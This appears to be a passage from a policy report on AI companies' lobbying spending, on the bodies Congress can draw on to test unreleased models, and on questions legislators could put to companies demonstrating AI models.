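The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap and match the quarterly amounts that Ithildin lists for OpenAI and Legilist lists for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI's 2025 total is Ithildin's three-year total of $5.01 million minus the totals for the two earlier years. The first-quarter figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) pointed out.

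Other published totals are higher. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million, about $1 million more than the table gives to the end of 2025, although its figure for 2023 is only $210,000. The article apparently adds Anthropic's payments to outside lobbying firms. House guidance tells companies to include those payments in their own reported expenses, so the article may count them twice.

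OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the latest quarter, July to September 2026, up 23% from the second quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending grew at the same rate as the group's, the two companies spent about $3.9 million. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

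The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That is about 12 times what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported spending on lobbying since 2023, though the total also includes money from other donors, such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

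None of these figures is a good guide to how much a company demonstrates its products. Companies round their lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, so a $3,000 dinner might not change the reported total. The totals also don't show which laws a company wants. Anthropic was spending more than OpenAI while drafting its own safety law, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, can't have been quite right when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

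### Independent sources of expertise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have its own experts on new technology. The office produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and it cost a little over $20 million a year in the 1990s. A board of senators and representatives from both parties oversaw the work, so members had a direct say in what the office studied and received the results. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. That law lets the board issue subpoenas, so a revived office would not have to rely entirely on a developer's goodwill to learn about an unreleased AI model.

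The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over part of this work and expanded it in 2019 with a dedicated science and technology team. Committees can request assessments, and GAO publishes most of its reports. It generally studies technologies through documents, research and interviews, and has no routine access to unreleased models. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but private companies can usually decline to help. In 2025, GAO assessed the environmental effects of generative AI and found that companies generally did not report details of their energy and water use.

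The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models. In 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. Trump's order of June 2026 added voluntary cybersecurity tests before release. The centre works for the executive branch and has published some of its evaluations. Members of Congress normally see its other results only if the centre or the company shares them.

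Britain's AI Security Institute also gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers. It reports to the British government and has no obligation to Congress, but American legislators can read the evaluations it publishes, as they could with Mythos. The institute chooses what to publish, and a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating. Testers who depend on that cooperation may feel some pressure to soften their criticism, though there is no evidence that this affected the Mythos results.

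GAO is therefore well placed to advise Congress but poorly placed to test an unreleased model, and the reverse is true of the two government testing bodies. A committee could remedy this by having GAO staff review the testers' full results before a company's demonstration and attend the demonstration with the members. This remedy is an inference, not an existing proposal.

### Questions for a presenter

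A committee could also learn much more from a demonstration by questioning the presenter. The six questions here are inferred from the demonstrations since 2021 and are not an established checklist, although House Democrats asked Anthropic for some of the same information in their August 2026 letter.

- How many attempts did the company make, and with which version of the model? A recording picked from many attempts says little about reliability. Even ten successes out of ten leave room for doubt, because a model that succeeds 74% of the time would manage that about once in 20 tries. The version matters because the UK institute got quite different results from two versions of Mythos.

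- Who chose the task? Altman's post office bill and OpenAI's report on Einstein were both easy tests. A committee could have its own staff prepare several tasks and pick one during the session, so that the company could not rehearse it.

- What help did the model have? Claude needed specially built tools for the Equifax-style attack that Anthropic presented to a House roundtable in 2025. Members should also ask what the model knew about the target, whether anyone had planted a flaw, and whether a person stepped in when it got stuck.

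- Which safeguards were off? With its safeguards off, a model shows what someone who stole it could do. With them on, it shows what an ordinary customer could do, at least until the customer finds a way around them. The NCITE researchers showed reporters both, and a company could do the same for members.

- What failed? A company that demonstrates its model's successes should also describe its worst failures, including those outside the demonstration. An honest presenter may not know about every failure, as Anthropic apparently didn't in May 2026, so members should also ask how the company looks for them and get a promise of corrections.

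- What law does the company want? Lobbying reports need not include this, and a frightening demonstration can make members receptive to whatever remedy the company mentions next. Members should ask for the proposed text, whom it would exempt, and what it would cost the company. Anthropic had a complete draft law by October 2026, so this is not too much to ask of a large developer.

The committee should put these questions in a letter as part of a formal review, because knowingly giving a materially false answer in such a review is a federal crime, while making a false claim over dinner may not be. Written answers to a specific request do not legally count as lobbying contacts, so the public may never see them unless the committee publishes them.
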